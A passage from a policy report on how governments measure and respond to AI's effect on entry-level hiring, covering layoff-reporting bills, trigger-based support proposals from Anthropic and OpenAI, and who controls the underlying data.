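Governments have so far concentrated on asking employers whether AI caused their layoffs. The main U.S. federal proposal is the Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner introduced on 5 November 2025. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, and the figures would be published, according to Warner's office (*Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). The Senate referred the bill to committee, and it had not become law by 3 August 2026, when the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only the Take It Down Act, on intimate deepfakes, among enacted laws.

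The bill was one of six on AI and work that members of Congress introduced in the year to March 2026, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* by GovAI, a research organisation. Most of the six would improve data or pay for training. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI.

New York's experience supports that doubt. Since 2025 the state has asked employers that file notice of a mass layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers that answer yes must name the technology. In the first year, no business reported AI as a reason, according to the National Law Review. Either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or employers were not admitting it. The six employers in the California study had blamed AI in public, but companies may be more cautious on a government form.

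California is considering stricter rules. In an executive order of 21 May 2026, the governor told state agencies to gather data and identify early warning signs of disruption (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026). The order also set a 180-day review, ending in mid-November, of the state's layoff-notice law (Fisher Phillips, *California Governor Aims to Soften AI’s Impact on Workers*). That law applies to employers with at least 75 staff, usually when they lay off 50 or more people within 30 days. The 14 May version of a separate bill, SB 951, would require 90 days' notice of AI-driven layoffs that affect 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce (Reed Smith, *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption*).

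All these measures depend on layoffs. A bank that cuts its graduate intake from 200 a year to 100 without laying anyone off files no notice. To learn about entry-level hiring, governments would have to ask employers how many beginners they hired this year and last, and how many junior posts they left unfilled. Employers can answer both questions from their records without guessing at causes.

Interest in better data was still growing in summer 2026, when Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) described another push by two senators from different parties. The article also cited experts who expect AI to change tasks more than it causes mass unemployment. If they are right, even a complete count of layoffs would miss most of the effect.

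### Should support start automatically?

Two AI companies have proposed support that expands when the labour market passes a threshold. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, uses the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Savings accounts with a stake in economic growth, wage insurance, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who cannot find work, rules to slow displacement |
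| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly with new taxes |

For the highest tier, the company mentions levies on AI use, based on computing power, revenue or the amount of text a model processes, but it does not yet recommend any of them. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, released in April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption caused by AI exceeds defined thresholds. The benefits would phase out as conditions settled, The Next Web (2026) reports. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on unemployment rates and signs of displacement in particular regions or industries, according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*.

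The main argument for automatic support is speed. The United States has had a programme since 1970 that extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic argues that the programme's triggers can act late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass additional emergency extensions. If lawmakers agree on a rule before a crisis, they don't have to negotiate one during it, and the support can end without another vote.

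The main objection to a trigger specific to AI is that nobody can yet measure disruption caused by AI. A law that released money whenever the triple difference reached −0.16 would have done so after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, long before AI chatbots were in use. Data revisions could also switch such a trigger on or off. When the Stanford economists corrected their data in 2026, one of their within-firm estimates fell by more than half.

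Critics also worry that targeted support could miss workers who need it. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* warns that governments might design support for early-career workers and then discover that mid-career workers needed it more. It argues instead for general unemployment insurance that works for any shock. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to industry-specific support because it resembles Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct programme for workers hurt by foreign trade, whose restrictive rules left people out.

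A general trigger has the opposite weakness, because unemployment barely responds to a fall in entry-level hiring. Even the share of people aged 22 to 25 with a job hardly moved in the CPS, from 72.3% in the first ten months of 2022 to 72.0% between July 2025 and September 2026. Anthropic's framework would pay people who fail to find a first job after a documented search, which would help the group that unemployment insurance misses. But it places these payments in its tier for 10% unemployment, even though a graduate who can't find work needs the money just as much when unemployment is 4%. US unemployment has reached 10% only three times since the Second World War, in the early 1980s, in 2009 and in 2020.

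The hiring gap would also be a poor guide to when support should end. It lags hiring by years, so support tied to it would start and end late. Governments would do better to tie general support to general measures such as unemployment and the employment rate of young people. An unusual hiring gap could then prompt an official inquiry into its cause, with the authority to collect records from employers.

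### Which decisions the evidence can support

Whether the evidence is good enough depends on what a government wants to do with it, because some measures work whatever the cause of weak hiring and others work only if AI is the cause. Suppose two programmes each cost $100 million. One helps young people into first jobs and produces $150 million of benefits whether or not AI is a major cause. The other discourages firms from automating junior work and produces $200 million of benefits if AI is a major cause and nothing if it isn't. The table gives each programme's expected net benefit at the two beliefs from the Bayes example.

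| Programme | 25% belief in AI (slump) | 75% belief in AI (ordinary year) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with first jobs | +$50 million | +$50 million |
| Discourage automation | −$50 million | +$50 million |

The government can start the first programme without settling the argument about AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* likewise argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. The second programme requires more than 50% confidence, which the gap alone does not justify in a slump.

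Governments still need to choose programmes that help young people find work. Anthropic's review of the evidence found mixed results for traditional government retraining, and better ones for short courses connected to particular employers and sectors. It also found that tax credits for keeping staff can preserve jobs in a crisis but prop up weak firms. Iscenko and Curto Millet warn that governments will choose remedies that are too narrow if they treat weak entry-level hiring only as an AI problem. A coding course, for example, does little for someone who can't find a job because few employers are hiring.

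The evidence also justifies spending on better data. Even a modest chance that AI is keeping people from starting careers is worth investigating, and a survey of employers costs little compared with a benefit programme. If the slump turns out to have caused the gap, the same data will still help governments respond to the next slump.

Governments can't use the gap to judge whether a model is safe to release. Developers decide whether to release a model before employers have it, while hiring data reflect the effects of older models a year or more later. Changes in junior hiring don't reveal dangerous abilities, so the size of the gap is not a reason to trust or block a new model. The gap is also too uncertain to set the rate of a tax on AI, because estimates of how much of it AI caused range from almost none to most.

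### Who controls the data

The most detailed version of the indicator depends on the cooperation of ADP, a private company that decides who sees its payroll records. Nobody outside the project can check those records. ADP processes pay for more than 26 million US workers, but the dashboard's sample covers 4.6 million. If ADP ended the partnership, governments would lose the only monthly series that combines age and occupation for millions of people. Meng and Chen use only public data and publish their code, so anyone can repeat their main calculations, but their data is less detailed.

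AI companies also supply much of the rest. OpenAI researchers helped create the standard exposure score, and Anthropic produces the usage data that divide occupations by automation use. California's official tracker relies on both. If Claude gained many accountants as customers, accountancy's usage score could rise and set off an alarm based on it, even if accountants elsewhere had changed nothing. Anthropic acknowledges that data from a single company give an incomplete picture, and it has called for AI developers, including itself, to report how customers use their models and how this affects workers.

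Researchers' employers are a further concern. Google economists wrote the best-known argument that interest rates explain the gap, and Anthropic employees produced the observed exposure measure and several of the studies that use it. The belief that an AI company's products can replace staff may help the company sell them, but may hurt it if the belief leads to taxes or regulation. The 10% threshold for rules that slow displacement also comes from a company that would be subject to those rules. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but a government shouldn't rely on any one of these companies for both the measurement and the policy.

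Official statistics could replace some of the private data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), published in August, gives agencies an official way to group occupations. The records behind the QWI already link employers to their workers but don't include occupations. If employers added job titles to the reports they already file, the Census Bureau could calculate the gap for most of the private sector. Adding a question about AI use would let it compare firms that use AI with those that don't, as the Danish researchers have done. The official figures would still appear months late, so the private dashboard would remain useful for faster estimates, which could later be checked against the official ones.
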